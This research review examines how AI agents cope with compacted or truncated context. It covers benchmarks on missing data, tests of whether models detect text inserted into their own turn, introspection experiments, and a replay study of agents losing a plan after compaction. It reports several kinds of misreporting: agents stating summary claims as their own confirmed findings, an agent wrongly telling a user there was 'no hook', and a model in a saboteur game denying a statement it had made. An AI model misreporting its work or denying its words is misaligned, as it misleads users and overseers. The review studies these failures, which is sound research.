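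People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught missing facts about as often as wrong ones, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Neither remedy applies completely to an agent with a shortened context. Placeholders can't help a reviewer of medical notes, because nobody knows where the gap is, but a harness can mark where text was removed. Listing the facts first works for medical notes because the reviewer can take them from the transcript. An agent that has lost its early messages could only list what sessions like its own usually contain, such as a request, some constraints and some test results. That list might prompt it to ask whether there were any constraints, but it would not reveal an unusual one.

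### Files and tool results that arrive incomplete

Agents can also lack information because it never entered their context, as when a file is missing data or a tool returns only part of a result. Sometimes the user's question reveals the gap, because it asks about a column that isn't there. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took answerable questions about spreadsheets and other data files and made them unanswerable by deleting a necessary column, some values or a whole file, or by introducing contradictory data. A model got full credit if it declined or asked for clarification and gave the right reason, and half credit if it noticed the problem but answered anyway.

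GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models, at 24.2%. The models averaged 16.5% on deletions and 0.5% on contradictions. The researchers also examined cases from one of their two question sets in which a model had not declined at all, and in about three-quarters of them the model had given an unsupported answer without mentioning any problem. All the scored questions were unanswerable, so the scores don't measure how often the models would wrongly object to a complete file.

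The question often contains no clue either. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive with 4,772 documents from 1920. The assistant's search tool returned at most 20 results, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro similar results in two wordings, only one of which stated the limit, and counted the answers that claimed more than the search supported.

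| What the original wording left out | Overclaims with the original wording | Overclaims with the limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| The list stopped at a maximum number of results | 74 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| The search covered only the first million characters | 120 of 120 | 9 of 120 |

In the million-character cases, the original output included the statement that the tool had "Searched the FULL text", so the models were repeating a false statement rather than overlooking a gap. The capped lists are closer to silent truncation, but the 46 acceptable answers don't necessarily show that a model suspected anything. The grading accepted "the search found 20 documents", which is true whether or not the list was capped.

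A second model did not catch the errors. When Jeffries showed models the original tool output and a false answer based on it, they accepted the answer every time, but they rejected it every time when the limit was stated. Asking whether the answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, made no difference unless the models also received the missing facts. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a stronger model cannot supply a fact about completeness that the tool's output leaves out. A complete list of 20 documents can look exactly like the first 20 of 4,772, just as two different histories can have the same summary.

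Jeffries's test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because each model saw a single result and could not search again. An agent that can keep working may make up for a loss without identifying it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux computer's activity. The agent's harness cut tool results at a fixed length, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. In the cut results, one list of data near the end reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while an earlier list reached it in 99.3%.

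In a controlled test, the agent found the faulty process in all 15 runs with cut results and in 14 of 15 with complete results. The typical run took 68 tool calls with cut results and 53 with complete ones. It took 76 when the researchers reordered the data so that the cut removed the list naming the faulty process. The process was so active that it also appeared in other results. In a harder case from a real system, where the cause was less conspicuous, the agent was right in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with cut ones. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent received everything, and extra tool calls may be the only visible sign that something was cut.

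These cuts did leave a trace, because each shortened result broke off in the middle of its data format. Sehgal and colleagues counted calls and answers, and we can't tell from those counts whether the agent recognised the broken ending as a cut.

An explicit marker seems to change what agents do next. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 coding runs by two open-weight models and found 518 tool results that carried a truncation marker. The agent's next step was a narrower request 76.9% of the time when the marker came with advice, such as how to narrow the search, and 44.0% of the time when it did not. There were only 50 cases without advice, and the difference may partly reflect which tools and harnesses produced each kind of marker. Agents also do not always fetch the rest when they can. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined the logs of one program that connects coding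 agents to other services and found no case in which an agent asked for the next part of a shortened response. This did not hold in two other collections of logs.

A marker is also useful when the lost text can't be fetched. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models notes from an earlier session and asked them to correct a calculation. When a note had room for only some of the necessary figures, the models failed without any sign of trouble. A one-line statement about whether the figures were complete made the failure visible.

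### Asking a model whether its conversation is complete

No published study appears to have asked models whether text is missing from their conversation and counted how often they say yes when nothing is. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted eight open-weight models' earlier reasoning during sessions with tools, without telling the models, and left the actions and results in place. The effect on the share of tasks solved ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, depending on the model. The researchers also measured repeated tool calls, but did not ask the models whether they had noticed the deletions. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest design. It includes untouched conversations for comparison, but the altered ones have text inserted rather than removed.

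*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) gives anecdotes from ordinary use in which people referred to an earlier session that the model could not see. One model responded with a request for details, without mentioning that it had no record of the session. In another chat, the user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?"

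A proper test would ask a model the same question about both shortened and intact conversations. Without the intact ones, a model that always reports gaps would seem able to detect them. For the same reason, agents' remarks after compaction can't show whether agents notice missing text unless someone also checks what they say when nothing is missing.

The test would also need to vary the traces that the cut leaves. A conversation that starts mid-sentence, or with a reply to an absent message, gives a model evidence that text is missing. A cut between two topics may leave no trace, in which case the model can only guess.

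Software outside the model doesn't face this limit. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) tested a check that works on the stored bytes of a conversation. In sessions with each of two models, it flagged all 126 altered histories and raised no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. Such a check needs a record of the original, which a harness can keep but a model working only from its context does not have.

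## Can a model tell its own earlier words from text put there by something else?

After compaction, a model's turn may contain first-person statements that the summariser wrote. For example, the summariser might write "I ran the tests and they all pass" based on a long, inconclusive test log. An agent that recognised this as a later report could check it before relying on it, but might accept it unchecked if it mistook the sentence for its own earlier words.

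Style does little to help an agent tell its own earlier replies from a summary, because the same model often writes both. The agent would have to know whether it wrote a sentence at that point in the session, while the evidence was in its context. The closest experiments use prefills (text that someone else puts in the model's reply) instead of summaries, and ask the model whether it wrote them.

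### Asking a model which words are its own

A model that disowns an inserted message about seizing power may simply disapprove of it, without recognising that it didn't write it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore used trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. The researchers asked each model 1,527 such questions in seven wordings and kept those for which it chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences, and seven other models had enough to be included.

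The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

- In the model's reasoning. Closed models don't accept inserted text there, so the researchers opened a visible thinking block in the reply instead.
- At the start of the answer, as about 25 words that broke off in mid-sentence.
- Earlier in the conversation, as a complete reply. The user then asked for one final answer.

The inserted text argued either for the model's usual choice or for the other one. In the main tests, the model had written this text itself, in response to a separate request that told it which side to take. When an agent's own model writes a summary, it does so in much the same way.

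The researchers measured *detection* and *resistance* separately. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. For resistance, they checked whether the model drifted back to its usual answer, even if it didn't mention an insertion.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on their position, and never flagged an untouched conversation. When it said that text was not its own, this was therefore strong evidence of an insertion, but if half of all conversations contained one, its claims that the text was its own would be right only 52% to 61% of the time. The detection rate was lowest for complete earlier replies, which are the closest of the three kinds of insertion to a summary in the model's turn. Four of the other models, including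 DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged almost nothing.

Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Where the text was | Flagged it but went along with it | Returned to its usual answer without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In one example, the inserted reply chose upbeat pop as background music. When asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 wrote "Lo-fi beats" and gave its reasons without mentioning the switch. In another, the inserted reply preferred an open-plan office. Opus 4.5 chose a private nook, but accepted the inserted reply as its own and supplied a motive for it: "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

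Resistance would protect an agent less than these figures suggest. Opus 4.5 could return to lo-fi because it prefers lo-fi in any conversation. It has no such preference about whether a particular test run passed, so it would have no default answer to return to if a summary misstated the result.

### How much the question matters

The researchers got those detection rates with a question that told the model about "prefill attacks". The model detected less in all conditions when they simply asked whether it had written every word of its earlier turns. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. For complete earlier replies, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success on altered and untouched conversations, where guessing gives 50%) rose from near chance to about 70%.

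Formatting probably explains much of the 95% figure. When Opus 4.5 flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes in reply to a casual question. When it flagged complete earlier replies, it mostly cited a voice unlike its own or a contradiction with its final answer. These reasons are also self-reports, so they may not be what determined its verdicts.

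A warning in the system prompt also raised Opus 4.5's detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. But in untouched conversations that contained an earlier reply, the model backed away from what it had really said 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning. A harness that warns an agent about text it didn't write may therefore make it doubt some of its own.

Models rarely comment on whether earlier text is their own unless asked. In a further test, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in existing conversations and told 14 models simply to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned the replacement, and only rarely. A working agent is in the same position after compaction, because nobody asks it which sentences it wrote.

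When the researchers did ask, Opus 4.6 scored best. About 80% of the time, it would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one. However, all 14 models saw the same conversations, so they can't all have written the original turns. The score therefore reflects how well a model spots a reply that doesn't belong in the conversation, which is easier than recognising its own words.

### Cues that mislead

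*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used preference questions to separate the effect of style from that of content. When a different model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose nearly fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold, but the odds that the model would flag the text less than doubled.

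Claude models may therefore recognise more easily that a summary isn't their own writing when a different model wrote it than when the same model did. This would not help every agent, since Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model that detected insertions above chance, showed no measurable sensitivity to style. Style also doesn't show whether a summary is accurate.

Longer transcripts contain more cues of this sort. The researchers collected 17,835 transcripts of coding tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and asked models whether they had written the assistant's part. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the coding tasks and was near chance on the chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, which would not be expected if the models were using a general ability to recognise their own work.

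A fault in the testing software was part of the explanation. When the Inspect toolkit reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its verdicts, which changed substantially without them. Harnesses also wrap summaries in headings and labels. An agent that says "I didn't write this" may be responding to the labels, which are useful only if the harness applies them consistently.

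GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to say they had written a coding transcript when the attempt had solved the task. If a developer asks such a model "Did you make this change?", the answer may depend more on whether the change worked than on who made it. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied writing nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

Other studies of whether models can recognise their own text have had similarly mixed results. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reviews several tests. In one, by Bai and colleagues, ten models rarely beat chance and tended to attribute high-quality text to the GPT and Claude families, regardless of who wrote it. In other tests, the results depended on the format, the subject and the wording of the question.

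### Finding an edit in one's own story

A summary can also mix an agent's own words with someone else's. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell the two apart. One model wrote a story, the same model or another changed part of it, and the first model then had to identify the changed part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely with the pair of models. In some pairs, one model was better than the other at spotting its partner's edits.

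Models did worse on longer stories, and edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. Both results are discouraging for agents, whose sessions are far longer than a story and whose summaries usually come at the start of the context. The task was also easier than an agent's in one respect, because the question stated that an edit existed. The results show that a model can often pick the most likely place for an edit, but it might still report many edits in stories that nobody has changed.

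### Reports that draw on internal states

In all these tests, a model could judge whether text was its own from tags, tone and contradictions, as an outside reader would. It might also have evidence that such a reader lacks. For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a series of layers, and it can use the results through attention when it processes later tokens. If a model's report depends on these activations as well as on the visible text, the model has some privileged access.

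In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) tested this by directly changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey used the difference to represent the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added one of these differences to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

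A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that has already started talking about oceans could infer the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, a model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

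In a second experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it normally said the word was an accident. Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence, leaving the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

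In two controls, injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have this effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on activations from before the answer. Lindsey's interpretation is that the model checks a reply against what it had been about to say, using results already computed for earlier tokens. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models.

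### Swapping the stored intention

Injected concepts do not occur in ordinary use. In a later experiment, G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) used stored results from real prompts instead. They paired a vague request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with a specific one about haggis. They found that Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, tends to settle on a topic before it writes the first word of its answer.

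When they gave it the vague request and started its answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported that someone had supplied the opening. They then replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from the haggis request, leaving the visible text unchanged. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 56% and 99% across five subjects. Afterwards, it was below 1% in four of them and 16% in the fifth.

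The reverse swap produced false alarms, in which the model disowned answers it had written. The model answered the vague request freely, and the researchers then swapped in the stored results from the specific request. This worked in all eight subjects when the researchers could choose the moment of the swap, but in only five when they made it at the first word. The swap could also work after the answer was finished, so the comparison seems to happen when the model has to give its verdict.

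The model computes the stored results from the text, and would compute practically the same ones if the harness sent that text again. They indicate what the model was likely to write at that point, but don't record whether it actually wrote the text there. If an inserted sentence is one the model might well have written, this comparison won't help the model detect it. That may be one reason why Opus 4.5 missed so many insertions that it had written itself in another request.

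G. and Lindsey also found a kind of recognition that doesn't appear in models' reports. They measured how widely a model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Each of five models was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The smallest models showed no such difference, and neither did Llama's *base model*, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant.

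This recognition works differently from the explicit verdict. The verdict flipped when the researchers swapped all of the model's activations except the part that tracks surprise and uncertainty, but not when they swapped only that part. A model can therefore treat inserted text differently from its own while still claiming to have written it, much as Opus 4.5 resisted insertions that it didn't flag.

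### Introspection, or a sense that something is odd?

Lindsey's first experiment has drawn the most criticism. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for calling a self-report introspective. The model must have privileged access to its own state, and it must represent that state as a state, as in "my normal processing was disturbed", not merely react to it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would report accurately without meeting the second condition.

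Singh and colleagues first showed how easily a test can fail the first condition. In earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues, a model learned from examples to predict labels derived from its own activations, which looked like access to its internal states. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words alone, before the model had processed them, and it predicted the labels at least as well. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's success nearly vanished.

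Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition by design, since the injection leaves the text unchanged. But an injected concept also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that only detects something odd would give the same answers. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the oddity came from the prompt, with no change to the model's activations. They told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

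Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms. But they also reported injected thoughts when the prompt had caused the obsession. They still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a sensitivity to anything irregular.

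The criticism is inconclusive for Claude. Outsiders cannot inject concepts into Claude's activations, so the control has been run only on open-weight models, which may work differently. The criticism also does little to undermine the "bread" experiment, in which the injection made the model less likely to object, and only when the concept matched the forced word. Merely detecting that activations had been disturbed would not explain why the match mattered. The result could be explained by the model comparing the word with its earlier state, whether or not that counts as introspection.

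For someone who has to rely on an agent's reports, the first condition matters more than the second. A smoke alarm has no concept of smoke, but it is useful if it responds to smoke and not to toast. The models that Singh and colleagues tested had a practical weakness like that of an alarm set off by toast, because their reports did not distinguish a change inside the model from a strange prompt. This matters after compaction, when much of an agent's context may look strange for harmless reasons.

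### How an internal change becomes a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) traced the steps between injecting a concept into a model and the model reporting it. They gave three small open-weight models a prompt with ten marked tokens, injected a concept at one of the ten or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored the first token of the answer, so the model had no output of its own to draw inferences from. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

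| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Named a position when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

The researchers then looked for which of each model's *attention heads* were responsible. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. A set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers took the gate heads' output from an injection at one position and the router heads' output from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position about 3% to 5%.

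When the gate heads' output was set to its normal value, the models tended to answer "none" even when the router heads carried the location of the change. Information about a change can therefore be present in a model without reaching its answer, so a model's denial is poor evidence that it has no such information.

Zou and colleagues also dispute the line that Singh and colleagues draw, though the disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. They argue that noticing an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't pass through the model's own output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. In their controls, injecting random numbers of the same size left accuracy below chance, which shows that the models responded to more than the size of the disturbance. But their task had no trials like the obsessive prompt, and they had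 kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. The models also had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than those that run most agents.

### What compaction leaves to introspect on

Whatever we call this ability, it relies on results stored at earlier positions in the context. In Lindsey's experiment, these were the positions of the sentence, and in the haggis experiment, the positions of the user's message. The router heads that Zou and colleagues found attend mainly to the token just after the injected one. Compaction by summary removes these positions and the results stored there, so even a model with perfect introspection could learn only how it is reading the summary.

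A model may also misjudge replies that the harness keeps word for word. If it judges a reply by whether the preceding text would have led it to say that, removing that text can change its judgment. It might see a genuine reply as unintended because the request that prompted it is gone, or a false statement as natural because the summary leads up to it. None of these experiments used compacted sessions, so how often this happens is unknown.

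The recognition that shows up as greater certainty could still work, since it needs only the text. But a summary written by the same model would also seem familiar, so this recognition wouldn't help the model tell a later summary from a remark made at the time.

### Is compaction by the provider an exception?

A provider controls the computers that run the model, so it could in principle keep internal states as well as text. OpenAI describes its encrypted item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning", which could mean text or internal states. According to its earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service kept all user messages word for word and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the item. By that description, a user's rule about Friday deployments would stay in plain text, and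 it would be the agent's own part of the record whose form is uncertain.

Two sources, neither authoritative, indirectly suggest that the item contains text. ExOpenAI, a software library for using OpenAI's services, describes the encrypted field as the content of a "compaction summary". *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), a third-party guide, says that OpenAI's servers decrypt the item, put a handoff message in front of it and feed the result to the model.

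The size limit also makes it unlikely that the field holds a full copy of the model's internal states. The field can hold about 10.5 million characters, far more than a summary needs. But Llama-3.1-70B stores about 330,000 bytes for each token in its context, so at that rate the field would hold the states for only about 32 tokens. OpenAI's models differ and could use a much more compressed form, so this calculation doesn't rule out every kind of internal record.

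xAI offers a similar service. According to xAI's *Context Compaction*, a single opaque item preserves the system prompts, attached files, earlier reasoning and a shortened record of the turns, and the model continues "as if the full history were still there". The same description mentions dropping verbose tool output, so the full history is not there. An agent that continued in that manner would be a poor witness to what it had lost.

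Researchers have built exceptions. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of compaction methods, treats shortening a model's stored results separately from the written summaries that agents use. *MEMENTO* (2026) combines the two. Its model reasons in blocks, summarises each block and then loses access to it. The model keeps the summary's stored results, which it computed while it still had access to the block. When the researchers discarded these results and recomputed them from the summaries alone, performance fell by 15 percentage points, although the words were identical.

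The stored results therefore carried information from the removed text that was missing from the summary. This information helped the model solve problems, but that is different from being able to report what the text contained or who wrote it. The advantage lasts only as long as the system keeps the stored results, so a harness that saves the summary as text and restarts from it loses the advantage.

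## What do agents say and do after their history has been compacted?

In the experiments with inserted text, researchers asked the model to look for it, but after an ordinary compaction the agent goes back to work without being asked. To study this case, Woolford and Suzuki took a coding session in which an agent had settled on a plan shortly before its first compaction, and reran it from that moment under different compaction methods. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model running on the researchers' own computer, so they could read all of its reasoning and compare what it wrote about its past with what had happened.

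### The lost decision

The session came from a tool that produces coding sessions in bulk, with Claude Sonnet playing the user. Nobody had designed the session to test compaction. The user was running Pi in a terminal, and text copied from it with the mouse had line breaks where the screen had wrapped, trailing spaces and extra indentation. The user asked the agent to find the cause, to fix one case with an ordinary Pi extension (an add-on that changes how Pi works), and to report anything that an extension couldn't do.

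The agent read Pi's code and found that Pi gives extensions the live object that runs its screen. An extension could therefore add an invisible element to the screen, use it to reach that object, and wrap the object's copy function to clean the text before copying it. The user could then select and copy as before. The agent chose this plan in its reasoning but never stated it in its visible messages.

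Compaction happened before the agent had written any of the extension. In the original session, which used pi-vcc, the new context contained none of the reasoning about the plan. The agent then concluded that an extension couldn't intercept the copy, although the facts it needed were in Pi's code. It built something else and told the user that mouse copying had "no hook". When the user pushed back, the agent found the route again.

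### Replaying the compaction

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction, including the project files and the terminal record. Every run started from this saved session and ended when the agent handed control back to the user or reached a time limit. The limit was 90 minutes, or 155 for the runs without compaction, which used a slower setup. A run counted as keeping the plan if the agent had committed code (saved it to the project's history) that cleaned the text when a user copied it with the mouse in the ordinary way.

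None of the three compaction methods put the decision itself into the new context, because all three leave out the agent's reasoning.

| Model and method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no compaction | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Qwen, transparent-compact-pi | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| Qwen, transparent-compact-pi without its guidance | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Qwen, transparent-compact-pi without access to old reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
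| Qwen, Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Qwen, pi-vcc | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, transparent-compact-pi without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The agent kept its plan in every uncompacted run, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain why it so often changed course after compaction. These runs needed a larger context window and slightly different settings, but the agent kept its plan in seven of ten transparent-compact-pi runs on the same settings, about the usual rate.

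The agent kept its plan about twice as often with transparent-compact-pi as with either alternative. The advantage was 34 percentage points over pi-vcc and 31 over the summary. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 10 to 50 points, so the true advantage could be modest or very large.

Three instances of Claude Opus scored the runs without knowing which method had produced them, and they always agreed on whether a run had kept the plan. Four other models later scored Qwen's runs. Three of them agreed with the Claude instances on at least 301 of 305 packets of code. The fourth agreed on only 237, mainly because it failed to find the code in many packets.

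The score measures whether an agent kept to the plan it had chosen, not how good its work was. Most of the agents that dropped the plan built a separate command for copying clean text, which is a reasonable design.

### How a plan can survive without being stated

Transparent-compact-pi differs from the other methods in several ways, so Woolford and Suzuki tested two reduced versions of it. The first omitted the guidance, which explains to the agent what kinds of content are missing, that surviving statements are earlier claims and not evidence, and how to search the full history. Without it, the share of runs that kept the plan fell by 11 percentage points. The drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18), and the test was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the guidance may have helped moderately or not at all.

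In the second version, the recovery tool could no longer return the agent's old reasoning, the only place where the decision appeared in words. The agent still kept its plan in 57% of runs, compared with 36% for pi-vcc and the summary combined. Most of these agents must have got the plan back some other way.

Just after working out the idea in its reasoning, the agent wrote in its visible text that it would check how an extension's part of the interface was "wired to the TUI instance", the object that runs the screen. Transparent-compact-pi keeps that sentence and a short form of the searches that followed, and an agent reading them can infer what the earlier agent was trying to do. In the version without access to reasoning, 28 of the 70 runs quoted or paraphrased the sentence, and 21 of those (75%) kept the plan, compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%). This doesn't prove that the sentence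 made the difference, because agents that read the record more carefully might have been more likely both to mention the sentence and to keep the plan.

Woolford and Suzuki conclude that a decision can survive compaction either as an explicit statement or through the words and actions that followed from it. They say this interpretation fits all their results, but they did not test it directly.

The runs with GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's hosted models, showed the widest gap. All 20 summaries described the session as a finished investigation, and 16 stated that Pi offered no supported way to intercept the copy. All 20 agents then dropped the plan. However, Terra was continuing a session that Qwen had started, and there were no uncompacted Terra runs for comparison.

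In a pilot of ten runs, pi-vcc cut off the user's request partway through without marking the cut. Five agents noticed the gap but thought the user had sent an incomplete message, so they stopped and asked the user to finish it. The other five carried on and lost the plan. The researchers left pi-vcc out of the Terra experiment after this pilot.

### An old doubt without its answer

Most agents that dropped the plan said they did so because an extension couldn't intercept Pi's copy function. They gave this reason in 8 of 11 such runs with transparent-compact-pi, 13 of 23 with pi-vcc and 14 of 22 with the summary. The agent had raised and resolved this doubt before the compaction.

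Six of the 15 uncompacted agents raised similar doubts again. All six decided in favour of the plan, most of them within a step or two, because the answer was still in their context. After compaction, an agent could arrive at the same doubt from Pi's code but no longer had the answer. Some agents wrote, based on the same few lines, that the copy function was fixed, and others that they could replace it.

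What an agent expected to find in the key file seems to have affected whether it kept the plan. Across all the compacted Qwen runs, agents that had mentioned intercepting the copy function before they reread the file kept the plan in 65 of 76 cases (86%), compared with 38 of 86 (44%) for agents that read it without having mentioned this. Among agents that reread the file, 70% had already mentioned the idea under transparent-compact-pi, compared with 33% under pi-vcc and 23% under the summary. Again, this is a correlation, and longer runs or more diligent agents may explain part of it.

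The summaries often contained the wrong answer. Qwen wrote 35 of them, and in 26 it stated flatly that an extension couldn't do what the agent had planned. But a summary's conclusion had no clear link to the outcome in these runs, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen steps. Losing the plan and the steps that led to it may have been enough to cause the failures.

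A bug in a commercial product had similar effects, although nothing was summarised. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change in March 2026 was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but it went on deleting reasoning on every later turn. The agent still had a record of its actions but not its reasons for them, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic took more than a week to trace the cause. The update credits users' reports with helping to expose the problem and doesn't mention any agent reporting that its reasoning was missing.

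### Taking the summary's word as one's own

Agents that worked from Pi's summaries usually recognised that their information was second-hand. In their reasoning, nine of the 35 named compaction, and another 22 cited the summary or described earlier work as something they had been told about. None showed any awareness that the agent had already decided to intercept the copy function.

The agents could not have known this from the summary, because the model that wrote it never saw the decision. They could still have checked the summary's verdict, but Woolford and Suzuki found that they checked claims selectively. Twelve agents doubted a particular claim in the summary and tested it, almost always the one about trailing spaces, which was quick to test. The verdict about the copy function was harder to test, and the agents accepted it.

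In the clearest cases, agents presented a claim from the summary as their own finding. One used the phrase "as established" when rejecting a plan. Another wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection", referring to the copy function. A third named the summary as its source and quoted the verdict, but then stated the conclusion as a fact, giving the claim more weight than the source deserved.

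These source errors are understandable. The same model had written the summary, which described the agent's own session, so it was natural for the agent to write "I confirmed earlier". The phrase is wrong because the earlier agent had reached the opposite conclusion. An agent with only the summary can't discover that, but it can write "the summary reports" instead of "I confirmed" to allow for the summary being wrong.

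Agents using transparent-compact-pi did something like this more often. One introduced a claim with "From my earlier investigation (pre-compaction, now needs verification)". Their guidance included an instruction to separate earlier claims from evidence, so they may have made such remarks only because they were following instructions. The remarks would still be useful, since an agent that labels a claim as unverified is more likely to check it.

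Models can be wrong about where even a single word came from. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open-weight models a series of word pairs. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. When asked who had supplied the second word right after each pair, the models always recognised the words they had made up. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they were right about 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%.

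Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38% and 76%, so the models tended to credit the user. The agents in Pi made the opposite mistake and claimed too much as their own. Ranjan and colleagues also asked for confidence ratings, but in the delayed test the ratings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models were fairly small and the task was artificial, but the results suggest that once other text has come in between, neither a model's claim to have written something nor its confidence in that claim is reliable.

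A larger model made a similar mistake in AI Village, a long-running project in which agents work together and keep summarised memories. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game there with secret saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in a public progress update that it was one of them, then denied having said so. When another agent produced the timestamped log, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

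### Knowing there is a gap and knowing what is in it

An agent can learn from the notice above a summary that something is missing, but not what. Several agents in Woolford and Suzuki's study knew there was a gap but not what was in it.

One agent working from a summary wanted to look at its earlier evidence again, but correctly noted that it couldn't because the evidence was in the compacted history and it had no recovery tool. An agent using pi-vcc had a recovery tool but guessed instead. It noted that the investigation had been compacted, wrote what "the conclusion was probably", and continued from that guess. An agent using transparent-compact-pi could name the question it had been working on, which was how mouse copying worked, and had a tool that could have returned the answer. It tried to reconstruct the answer from the visible record instead, and got a different answer.

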